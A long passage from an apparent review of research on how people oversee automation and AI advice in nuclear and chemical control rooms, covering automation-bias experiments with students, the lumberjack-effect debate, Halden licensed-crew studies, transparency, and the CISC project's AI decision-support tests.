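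Telling operators that they may overrule the AI would have helped at most one of these 11. The others needed to look at more readings or to notice the ones already in front of them. It might help if companies made operators write down a reading and say what it implies before they see the AI's diagnosis, but these experiments did not test that.

The kind of failure people experience in training also matters. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used the same life-support task with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter afterwards told these students how many faults they had detected.

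In the main session, the aid correctly signalled nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. After experiencing this one failure, the warned students did almost as well as the trained students. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the trained group missed it too.

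The aid reported the last fault but diagnosed it wrongly. About 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and training made no difference. Students who had learned that the aid could miss faults watched the plant more closely when the aid was silent, but did not check its diagnoses more carefully. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses better, but paid no more attention when the aid was silent.

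The Berlin results partly conflict with those of Muir and Moray, who had seen distrust spread between functions of one component. The Berlin students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, which Lee and See call functional specificity. This specificity makes training more expensive, because a company would have to show operators each important way its AI can fail. Operators might still be unprepared for a failure that the company's engineers had not foreseen.

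*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, written before the 88-student experiment, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The later results are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-prepared students sometimes followed bad advice. But exposure to failures considerably reduces some errors.

The figures also aren't precise or consistent enough for risk analysis. Two errors among 44 students is a rate of about 5%, but with so few people the true rate could be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is above the failure probability of 0.1 that analysts usually allow for an operator's response. Among Berlin students who used similar aids and had no experience of wrong diagnoses, the rate ranged from about 20% to about 75% across experiments, so it would be a mistake to treat any one of these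 figures as the human error rate for AI advice.

### The lumberjack prediction

Researchers have turned concerns like Bainbridge's into a general prediction that the higher the degree of automation, the better the routine results and the worse the results when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall.

Two of the Berlin researchers and two colleagues in the United States tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation on a task such as process control, flying or air traffic control. The meta-analysis ranked aids that recommend an action as more automated than those that only analyse information, and aids that also carry out the action as more automated still.

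Few of the experiments reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by each result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers averaged these values across experiments.

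| Result | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Routine performance on side tasks | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As predicted, more automation was associated with better routine work, worse manual performance after a breakdown, and poorer situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the process is doing and will do next. The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine work. The result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant, and the result for workload was just short of significance.

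These averages show the direction and consistency of the effects, but almost nothing about their size. An experiment with two systems scores −1 whether the more automated one made people 5% slower after a breakdown or five times slower, and a company deciding whether to automate would need to know which. Small experiments also tend to miss real differences, and the method counts each miss as zero, so the averages may understate how consistent the effects are.

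The second row of the table also covers a narrower kind of failure than the name "lumberjack" suggests: people have to do the job by hand because the automation has stopped working, and they know that it has. The meta-analysis has no separate figure for mistakes involving an AI that confidently gives wrong advice, because it counted them together with questionnaire answers as signs of poor situation awareness.

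The researchers thought the danger begins when an aid chooses an action as well as analysing information. In six experiments that compared aids with and without this ability to choose, the tau for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the tau for manual performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

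The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to be the average of only two experiments, both from the Berlin laboratory. One of them is the 56-student experiment described above. In the last part of that experiment, all the students had to work without an aid. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or had listed actions had improved at stabilizing the system by hand, but those whose aid had carried out the actions had not. This suggests a boundary between recommending an action and performing it, one step later than the meta-analysis places it. That would make practical sense, because students who still carry out the actions get practice at them.

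Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so they doubt that data like these can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. If they are right, researchers will not learn from more small experiments whether the lumberjack effect occurs in complex systems, and need to look for it in realistic control rooms with professional crews.

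### Nuclear procedures and steam generators

Recent experiments are closer to nuclear work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been running its own, partly because much of its guidance on human performance rests on research from other fields, such as aviation and defence. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two experiments that compared ways of sharing work between people and automation during simulated emergency procedures. Under management by consent, the computer carries out steps when the operator tells it to. Under management by exception, it proceeds on its own unless particular circumstances arise, and the operator can step in.

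More automation did not reliably make the work easier. Management by exception increased workload and time pressure in some scenarios, particularly in simpler tasks. It also sped up responses in some types of task. Trust ratings were about the same under both arrangements. Measurements of brain and heart activity showed some effects that the participants' own ratings missed, so a company that only asked its operators whether they felt overloaded might miss them too.

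*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compares management by consent with management by exception among students. On a scale of 100, average time pressure rose from 19 under consent to 28 under exception. Overall workload rose from 22 to 25, which could be chance. The students responded about a fifth faster on a side task under management by exception, so the automation freed some of their attention. They may have felt more rushed because the computer was setting the pace. Such time pressure could be an early sign that a computer fails Bainbridge's condition of working at a speed people can follow.

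The students' workload was far lower than the operators' during the alarm flood at Toledo, so the comparison provides little evidence about how either arrangement would work with an overloaded crew.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to automation in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*. They tested several degrees of automation for controlling a steam generator, which uses reactor heat to boil water for the turbine. Two of the more automated schemes, consensual operation and high automation, had the best combined results. This agrees with the lumberjack prediction for routine operation but does not settle its prediction for failures, because a design can get the best combined score by doing well in ordinary operation even if it does badly in a rare failure. A company choosing between the two schemes would need separate results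 for cases in which the automation was wrong.

Commercial pressure is also behind this research. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation as new types of reactor approach deployment. Simplified nuclear simulators could help provide the missing evidence on failures. Researchers have already used one, Rancor, to compare three types of computer-based procedure, and such simulators make it affordable to put many people through the same breakdown.

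### From students to control-room crews

The main strength of all these experiments is that they can show cause and effect. The Berlin researchers could give the same fault to students with and without an aid, whereas the Toledo investigators could not rerun the day with a different display. The Berlin researchers also knew the right answer in every case and could see what each person had checked, and hardly any plant has records of both.

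How well the error rates carry over to a real plant is less certain. Professional operators know their process far better than a student who has trained for a day, and might notice at once that a diagnosis makes no sense. They also have much more to lose than a student earning €70. But the students could test a diagnosis easily. Two to four readings were usually enough, all of them were accurate, and they plainly contradicted the aid when it was wrong. Operators in a real upset may face misleading gauges and evidence that fits several explanations. I would therefore not assume that professionals do better overall, particularly since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in experts as well as novices.

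The students also worked alone. In a control room, a colleague might question a diagnosis, or might accept it because everyone else has. A supervisor may have to approve an action, and operators out in the plant can report what they see. An experiment on one person at a computer cannot show whether working with others helps.

Rare failures are the hardest thing to reproduce. In the first Berlin experiment, the aid failed after 18 correct diagnoses. If an AI were wrong only once in 1,000 diagnoses, each student would have to work for about 111 hours to meet one error on average, at that experiment's rate of six faults every 40 minutes. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits which take months or years to form in a real job had only a few hours to develop in their laboratory. They think their results may understate how much manual skill people lose. Checking might also decline much further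 over a year in which the AI was never wrong.

Using professionals would solve some of these problems but create others. Watkins and colleagues explain that licensed operators can reach a successful outcome in many ways, which makes it hard to compare crews. In some of the Commission's earlier experiments, a former licensed operator on the research team played the supervisor so that every participant had a similar experience. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it also means that participants don't have to decide what to do next, as real crews do.

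## Simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews

The Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, has run experiments on automation with professional nuclear operators since 1997. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts Halden among its main sources of data on how operators perform. The Halden results are the main evidence against the lumberjack prediction, which holds that the more a machine does, the worse people cope when it fails.

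A Halden crew works at the screens of a full-scope simulator. Process experts write scenarios in which faults develop and accumulate, so the crew has to watch for new faults while handling earlier ones. The simulator logs what the operators do and when, and experts score how well they handle the plant. The operators also rate their workload and answer questions that test their grasp of the situation. Licensed crews are scarce, so researchers often have each crew work with every version of the automation, in random order, and compare that crew's results across versions.

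### A search for crews that had lost track

In 2009 the laboratory let automation take a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power. It handled the control tasks and basic monitoring, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. None of the operators was used to automation that ran a whole plant. If Bainbridge was right, they should sometimes have lost track of what the plant was doing, which specialists call being out of the loop.

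Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden institute later searched the records for such moments, and described the search in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They first looked for unusually poor situation awareness or task performance, and for times when an expert watching the session had marked the crew as out of the loop. They then consulted video, simulator logs and interviews with the operators. This left 127 cases in which the operators were in the loop and 17 in which they probably were not. Experts examined the 17 closely and confirmed none of them.

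The two researchers had expected to find such cases, so they are less likely to have overlooked them through wishful thinking. But the search had no comparison group working with less automation. Each stage of the search could only remove cases, so the experts would never have seen a lapse that the first indicators missed. The crews were also new to the automation and had not had months of good results that could make them complacent.

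Jamieson and Skraaning had less success with an experiment from 1998. Three experts had written six scenarios and classified them by degree of automation. The original researchers deliberately let the automation and the task vary together, because in a real plant the degree of automation depends on the situation. If a crew struggled in a highly automated scenario, nobody could tell whether the automation or the scenario was the cause.

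The reanalysis compared the experts' classification with the number of automatic devices at work in each scenario, how long they ran and how much the operators did by hand. Changing the formula could produce almost any ranking, but none matched the experts'. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest, pessimistically, that the degree of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in real work. It seems safer to conclude only that people cannot rank automation across different tasks. Within one task the ranking is often obvious, since a computer that carries out a procedure does more than one that only displays it.

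### Who took part in the procedure experiments

Two experiments from around 2002 varied the degree of automation while participants followed a written procedure on a computer. One used a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on their situation awareness, workload or how they handled failures.

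A table in the 2018 talk describes these participants as licensed operators, but an earlier slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone. The slide is probably right, because it is more specific and Jamieson and Skraaning offer its description as a possible reason why they found so little. Their *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* also omits this experiment from its list of studies with participants other than students, though it includes the other procedure experiment. The published statistics imply only six participants, if each person worked at all three degrees of automation. Participants were also free to ignore the computerised procedures. The EDF experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how licensed crews respond to failures.

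The other experiment used licensed crews at Halden. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes it as a direct test of the lumberjack prediction. Eight crews of three carried out procedures by hand and with three increasing degrees of automation.

Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the reactor's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve in the same line. A further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the relief system operate again, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve repeatedly. The solution was not obvious, and some crews found it early, some late and some never.

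| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time after the failure | Slower | No reliable difference |
| Experts' score for handling the failure | Worse | No reliable difference |
| Workload | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Situation awareness | Worse | Better |
| Operators' own sense of being out of the loop | No formal prediction | Stronger |
| Operators' rating of how well they and the automation worked together | No formal prediction | Worse |

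The improvement in situation awareness is the most surprising result. A test for any difference between the four versions was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). A test for a steady rise gave stronger evidence (p = 0.01), and the rise accounted for about 30% of the relevant variation. Testing for a steady rise is reasonable because the prediction is about a trend. As the automation did more, the operators felt worse about it, but the questionnaire suggested that they understood the situation better.

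### The argument over levels of automation

The dispute began before Jamieson and Skraaning published this experiment, over the more general question of whether researchers should keep using scales of automation to predict human performance. David Kaber, who had helped develop one of the best-known scales, argued in 2018 that they should, and that they should also refine the scales. He accepted that individual experiments conflict and that the underlying models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, but he thought the scales were handy and that researchers had nothing better to offer designers.

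Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a convenient model is of little use if it predicts badly, and that they saw no reason to expect more detail to improve its predictions. They noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. Of those four, one found better routine performance with more automation among airline pilots, one found worse routine performance among military staff routing simulated drones, and two found no reliable difference.

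This is a fair complaint about how widely the meta-analysis applies, but it is weak evidence against the prediction. The drone experiment had only six participants, and the meta-analysis counted any difference that a small experiment failed to detect as zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt whether the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, and that doubt applies equally to the results they cite in their favour.

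They also describe practitioners who gave up on the scales. Several airlines abandoned written rules that arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. At a workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. These cases suggest that a company should describe what its AI does function by function instead of assigning it a level, but they don't show that people cope well when automation fails.

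The more damaging criticism of the Halden experiment came from Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of its four authors were defending their own meta-analysis, but their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

Their first objection was that a valve failed at Halden rather than the procedure system. They thought a proper test needs the support system to disappear or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step. In the experimenters' defence, the stuck valve did stop the automation, which could not go on to the next step until certain conditions were met. Real automation often fails this way, when something it depends on breaks. But the system never gave the crew false information, so the experiment did not test whether operators notice bad advice, which is the most important gap in the Halden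 evidence for AI oversight.

After each scenario, operators answered the situation awareness questionnaire about how important various plant readings had been, and researchers compared their answers with experts' answers. Wickens and colleagues argue that this partly measures general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the questionnaire distinguished between scenarios and had worked in another Halden experiment. These points support using it to measure whether operators understood what mattered, but they don't show whether operators knew the plant's current state or how soon they knew it. An operator who has to take over needs to know that state promptly. The improvement is therefore useful evidence that operators better understood what mattered, though perhaps not that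 they had better situation awareness in the full sense.

Wickens and colleagues also thought the paper gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that crews may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. That could well be true, but the ratings might equally reflect extra effort that had not yet affected performance. A company whose own crews gave such ratings would be unwise to dismiss them just because no one had made a mistake yet.

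The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only the half of the prediction about failures, though safety depends mostly on that half.

### What eight crews can rule out

The remaining objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. In a simplified comparison of two versions of the automation, suppose that more automation slows some crews and speeds up others, and that these changes have a standard deviation of one minute. Eight crews would have at least an 80% chance of revealing an average slowdown only if it was about 70 seconds or longer. Even if the measured average change was zero, the 95% confidence interval would include a true slowdown of up to 50 seconds.

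Whether 50 seconds matters depends on the plant. It would matter little to an operator with half an hour to act, but the operator in the earlier alarm-filter example had only two minutes to spare.

Small samples are even less informative about rare failures. If all eight crews had handled a fault correctly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 31%, about three times the usual allowance of 10%. The Halden experiments were not meant to measure such rates and should not be used to do so.

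Jamieson and Skraaning answered their critics in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised the statistical power to 0.94, and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). Power of 0.94 means a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers assumed, so they could still have missed a smaller one. But the larger analysis makes it hard to believe that automating these procedures caused a large loss of performance that, by chance, didn't show up in the eight crews.

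Jamieson and Skraaning are right that control room designers should not apply the lumberjack prediction from student experiments as if it were a law. If it applied strongly to every kind of automation, the crews' performance should have shown some sign of it. But as their critics point out, results from one kind of procedure automation, which never gave wrong advice, cannot show that more automation is harmless. Wickens and colleagues call the question open, which seems the best description.

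### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Designers can also try to prevent the problem by making automation more transparent, so that the display shows more of what the automation is doing, why, and within what limits. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three full-scope simulator experiments on transparency with licensed crews.

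Two of the experiments tested displays that showed crews what the automatic devices in individual parts of the plant were doing, and crews performed better with these displays. A modern reactor has many such devices, and any of them can change the plant without an operator asking for it. Controllers hold a level or pressure at its target, and automatic programs switch groups of equipment on or off in sequence. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at the time. Limitations keep readings within their operating range, and protections keep them within safety limits.

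In the third experiment, automation took over the procedures and controlled the plant, and separate displays showed it as an agent with its own activities. The benefit of transparency did not appear, so Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that transparency helps with agent-like automation just because it helps with components.

This third experiment appears to be the 2009 start-up study, since a later report by the same researchers cites the 2019 paper for a 2009 Halden experiment in which transparency could overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. If so, the start-up study found no crews out of the loop and no benefit from greater transparency. It also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, any of which could have obscured an effect.

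Other explanations are possible. A display that shows an interlock blocking a pump gives operators information about the plant that they can use at once. A display of an agent's activities gives them a second thing to follow, and they still have to work out what it means for the plant. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right. An AI that plans and carries out a start-up is much more like the agent in the third experiment than like an interlock, so the two successful experiments offer its designers little reassurance.

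### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

The later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), points out that "transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in engineering. Specialists in human performance mean that operators can observe the automation's goals, activities and limits. In fields such as remote control and computer networks, engineers mean that the technology works so smoothly that users seem to deal directly with the task and forget the technology is there.

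Automation that people don't notice can be a good design. A car's electronic stability control corrects a skid without showing the driver how it works, and few drivers would benefit from seeing that. But such automation can fail badly when designers wrongly assume that nobody will need to intervene. Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier models. The software ran in the background, and Boeing left it out of the flight manual and the pilots' conversion training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they had no good way to understand.

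The level controller that masked a clogging pipe could be made partly transparent. A display of the valve's position, with a warning when it drifts from its usual range, would show operators the part of the controller's behavior they need to see.

Skraaning and colleagues recognise that operators may never fully understand some kinds of AI. They propose an intermediate aim, attainable comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale for an otherwise opaque system's decisions so that they can justify and trust those decisions. This is sensible, but a rationale that makes people trust a decision will not necessarily help them notice when the decision is wrong. For calibrated trust, the rationale would have to look less convincing when the AI was mistaken, and none of the three transparency experiments tested whether this happens.

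The wider evidence on transparency is also mixed. The same report reviews tests of a well-known transparency model that the US military developed for computer agents. Performance and trust improved in only some experiments, and the effects on situation awareness were rare and weak. Studies supposedly testing the same model also used different displays, which makes it hard to say what worked.

### Comparing novices with former operators

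If novices responded to a control room the way professionals do, researchers could use novices for much of this work and save the few available licensed crews for the final tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has compared the two groups at its Human Performance Test Facility. It first ran three large experiments with novices, then repeated the approach with formerly licensed operators.

Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the repeat in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*. Former operators worked in pairs through an emergency procedure, using both a full-scale simulator with traditional panels and a simpler digital one that covered part of the plant. Their tasks were to check the state of equipment, detect changes and carry out actions. The researchers measured workload with questionnaires and recordings of brain and heart activity, and scored how accurately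 the operators communicated.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that their way of measuring workload was also valid for experienced people, and that results from digital simulators apply to traditional control rooms under certain conditions. This supports using simple simulators to study which tasks are demanding. However, the comparison did not measure how well novices and professionals catch automation errors. The share who follow a wrong diagnosis might be higher or lower among licensed operators than among the Berlin students, and this work cannot be used to estimate the difference.

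In the facility's later experiments on automated procedures, Watkins and colleagues asked participants about their general attitudes to automation before the tasks began. These attitudes predicted how participants used and judged the automation. Some people expect automation to be nearly perfect, and the researchers suggest that training could address such expectations.

### Failures that look like normal operation

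Halden's newer experiments address some of the criticism of its older ones. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes tests on a simulator of a small modular reactor, a type of plant that will probably rely more on automation. The scenarios involve what Skraaning calls systemic failures, in which the automation works as designed but the combined system goes wrong. The automation may keep working toward its target without detecting that a component has broken, or mask the fault by compensating for it. Two automatic systems may also work against each other.

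These scenarios resemble the AI failures that worry plant operators much more closely than a stuck valve does. The researchers study them by testing one operator at a time, so they lose the teamwork that made the older experiments realistic. In 2024 they were still trying to establish whether systemic failures harm performance, before testing ways to help.

Even these experiments use automation that follows fixed rules. A language model can give a wrong diagnosis in fluent technical language, with reasons that fit most of the readings. None of the studies described here exposed crews to such a diagnosis or followed them through months of use.

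Both gaps are hard to fill with conventional experiments. Suppose crews followed a plausible wrong diagnosis 40% of the time with one display and 20% with another. Researchers who showed each crew a single wrong diagnosis would need about 82 crews per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, 164 crews, is about twenty times the number in the Halden procedure experiment. Testing every crew with both displays would require fewer crews, but the Berlin students were more careful after meeting one wrong diagnosis, so a crew's second test would not be equivalent to its first.

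Regular training may be a more practical source of evidence. Licensed crews already practise on simulators, and the US regulator has a database of results from training scenarios. If trainers at several plants occasionally included wrong AI advice in those sessions, and recorded whether each crew checked it and what the crew did next, they could collect enough cases over a few years. Crews would be using the real AI between sessions, so the records could also show whether they were becoming less careful.

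## Experiments with AI advice in the control room

CISC, a research project funded by the European Union, tested AI advice on people running a simulated chemical plant. Its experiments were closer to a control-room operator's job than the Berlin students' life-support task was. The simulator had 80 alarms, the participants had written procedures to follow, and the AI told them what had failed and how to respond. Because the researchers treated the AI's advice as correct throughout, the results show how much good advice helps but not whether people would catch bad advice.

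### Four groups and three faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. Their average age was 25. After less than an hour of training, each ran a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each with more support than the last.

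| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everyone then faced three fault scenarios in the same order. Nitrogen maintains the pressure in the methanol tank. In the first scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen fails, and the participant has to set the flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself fails, and the participant has to switch to a backup. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the participant also has to slow the pump in the meantime to make the pressure fall less quickly.

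The third scenario is much harder because the fault is in the cooling system and nobody can repair it from the control room. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant, and must keep the reactor from overheating until 18 minutes have passed. This is also the only scenario with an alarm flood.

### How the software produces its advice

The main tool is an influence diagram, a network of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, built theirs largely from the physical equations of the tank. The software first looks for readings that do not fit together:

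**conflict = log [P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all the readings together)]**

The result is positive when the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. In an invented example, automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 4% of the time, so the two would coincide 3.8% of the time if they were unrelated. If they actually coincide only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 38 and its logarithm is positive, so seeing both at once suggests a fault. The software then tries possible faults and accepts one that removes the conflict, such as a failed control valve.

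To choose an action, the software predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. For each option, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by its cost (about $1 million for a tank explosion), adds up the results and recommends the option with the lowest expected cost.

The diagram works with ranges of values, so it might recommend a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program supplies an exact figure, such as 5.6. It was trained by reinforcement learning, trying out settings and scoring higher the closer the process stayed to its target. Because people cannot easily inspect how this program reaches its answer, participants see its figure only if it falls within the diagram's range.

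That rule guards against an implausible figure, but the two programs are not independent in the risk analyst's sense. The diagram identifies the fault, sets the band and decides which reinforcement learning program to activate. If the diagram identified the wrong fault, the exact figure could fall within the band and still be wrong.

The researchers also used a hidden Markov model, though no participant received advice from it. Such a model uses a sequence of observations to estimate the most likely state of something that can't be observed directly. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe fitting the model after the experiment to the plant readings, alarms and participants' actions. One of its three hidden states corresponded to people who were going to fail, and the model predicted failure in the third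 scenario with 95.8% accuracy. They suggest that such a model could identify operators who are likely to fail and prompt them to let the automation take over. It might be less accurate with new people or unfamiliar faults.

### Quicker on the easier faults

Groups 3 and 4 differed only in whether they had the AI, so Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared those two. The table gives average times in seconds.

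| Scenario | First action, no AI | First action, with AI | Response time, no AI | Response time, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nitrogen control fails | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply fails | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3. Cooling fails, with alarm flood | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

In the first two scenarios, people with the AI took their first action about three minutes sooner, which is a large benefit if they have only ten or fifteen minutes to respond. The difference in response time was statistically significant only in the second scenario. In the third, none of the differences was significant, and a test of overall performance found no evidence of a difference (p = 1.00).

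Some of the gain may have come from earlier notice rather than the advice. The suggestion box could announce a predicted failure before any alarm sounded, while Group 3 had no such warning. Setting the alarm to sound earlier might have saved some of the same time, but no group in the experiment received an early warning without advice.

The response times in the third scenario are hard to interpret because a later paper on the same experiment, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), defines the measure differently for that scenario, as how long the participant kept the reactor under control, up to 1,080 seconds. If the earlier paper used the same definition, the AI group lost control of the reactor 108 seconds sooner on average, although that could be chance. Under either definition, there is no good evidence that the AI helped during the alarm flood.

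Speed also did not clearly make the plant safer. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, found that the severity of outcomes, from a safe plant to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, was nearly the same for both groups. The preprint reports that the group without AI performed better overall, while the published version reports that the group with AI did.

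Coloured alarms are a much simpler improvement than an AI adviser, and they did seem to help in the hard scenario. Amazu and colleagues found that people who had them made fewer errors there than people whose alarms were all white (p = 0.03). But with about 30 comparisons between those two groups, one or two would probably look significant by chance, and the people with white alarms set the cooling more accurately. Still, a company worried about alarm floods might reasonably try better alarm priorities before it buys an AI adviser.

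### Did people understand less?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. The overall score on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the groups (p = 0.59). Only one of its six parts, frustration, was lower with the AI. If there were no real differences, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. Heart rates were also slightly lower in the AI group, but the difference was only borderline significant, and the researchers had usable data for just 31 people.

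Situation awareness appeared to be lower in the AI group. During each scenario, the researchers asked participants what was happening, why, and what would happen next, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied on the advice and learned less about the plant than those who worked through the procedures. Abbas and colleagues' eye-tracking results fit this explanation, since people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures.

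The two groups took slightly different tests, however. People without the AI had to say why an alarm had sounded and what they intended to do. The researchers asked the AI group about the AI, including what its suggestion was about and whether it was clear. They also asked that group the first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for many of the others. The lower scores could therefore partly reflect different questions at an earlier stage of the fault. Participants' ratings of their own awareness, collected by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups.

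The different questions might also explain an odd result within the AI group, where people who followed the advice more closely had better awareness scores. People who had paid attention to a suggestion would find it easier to answer questions about it. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that the AI increased awareness, which contradicts the comparison between groups in the same paper.

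### When obedience counts as success

Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and measured each participant's error as how far their control settings departed from those suggestions. This makes sense if the advice is always right, but someone who correctly rejected a bad suggestion would have scored worse than someone who followed it.

The AI's first suggestion did not always solve the problem. In the second scenario, the software first attributed the low nitrogen flow to the automatic control, then identified the failed supply ten seconds later. In the third, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which did not work, and then advised the participant to call the supervisor. But these were ordinary troubleshooting steps that the software soon corrected, so no participant had to notice a mistake that the AI would otherwise have persisted with.

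In the formula for uncaught errors, *p* was effectively zero, so the experiment could not measure what share of errors people would catch. The same limit probably applies to other studies that report only an average benefit. Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system that identified the right nuclear procedure, and made 25% fewer errors in 25% less time. Those figures can help a company decide whether advice is worth having, but they do not show what happens when the system picks the wrong procedure.

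Disuse was the only misjudgement of trust that the CISC experiment could reveal, and it was common. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and abandoned the AI. Some who used it skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

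Someone who drops advice because it seems to contradict a written procedure is acting roughly as a good overseer should. Here there was no real conflict, and dropping the advice hurt performance. A designer could reduce such false conflicts, and make real ones easier to spot, by using the same words and the same order of steps in the advice and the procedure.

Some people turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedures. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend a similar policy of using AI in urgent situations and traditional procedures when time permits. This would preserve operators' understanding of the plant in ordinary work, but they would rely on the AI most when they had the least time to check it. The results also give little support for the policy, because the advice made no clear difference in the scenario with the most alarms.

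One participant in the experiment tried to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. A company that adds a button for approving or overriding an AI should make sure that nobody can confuse it with another control.

### Predicting a failed response

If software could predict that an operator was about to mishandle an alarm, a supervisor could step in. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues try to make this prediction from data that a plant's control system can already record, because few operators would want to wear eye-tracking glasses at work. The data include how soon an operator first acted, how many alarms they acknowledged or silenced, and how many displays and procedures they opened.

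The researchers analysed 87 participants with two methods. Logistic regression gives each measure a weight (*b*), adds up the weighted measures (*x*) and converts the total into a probability:

**chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))**

They added or removed measures one at a time, keeping those that improved the prediction. They then built a Bayesian network, which also allows for links between the measures and can handle missing data. They report that some of the measures help predict the outcome.

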